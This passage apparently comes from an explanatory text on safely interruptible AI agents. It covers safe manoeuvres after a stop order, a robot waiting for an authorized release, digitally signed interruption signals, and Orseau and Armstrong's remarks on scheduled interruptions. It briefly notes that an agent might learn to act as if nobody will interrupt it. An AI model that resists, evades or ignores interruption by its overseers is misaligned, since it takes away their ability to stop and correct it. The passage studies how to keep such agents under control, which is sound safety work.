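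This answers most of the objection without giving the agent a veto. The order always takes effect immediately, and the only question is what the agent does in the next few steps. Developers must still make sure that a safe manoeuvre exists from everywhere the agent might go, which they can check with $p^f_m(s)$, the risk of following the manoeuvre for $m$ steps from state $s$. If a long bridge has nowhere to pull over, for example, the planner should treat it as risky and avoid it where it can.

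After an interruption, a robot should stay where it is until an authorized person releases it, even if it has stopped in an unapproved place. Not everyone who can reach the robot should have this authority. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an interruption signal could be a digitally signed message.

Approved points are most useful for interruptions that aren't urgent. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, or one that is told in advance when it will be stopped. Such an agent should prepare so that the stop disrupts its work as little as possible, for instance by reaching an approved point beforehand. But an agent that learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare, and they write that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.
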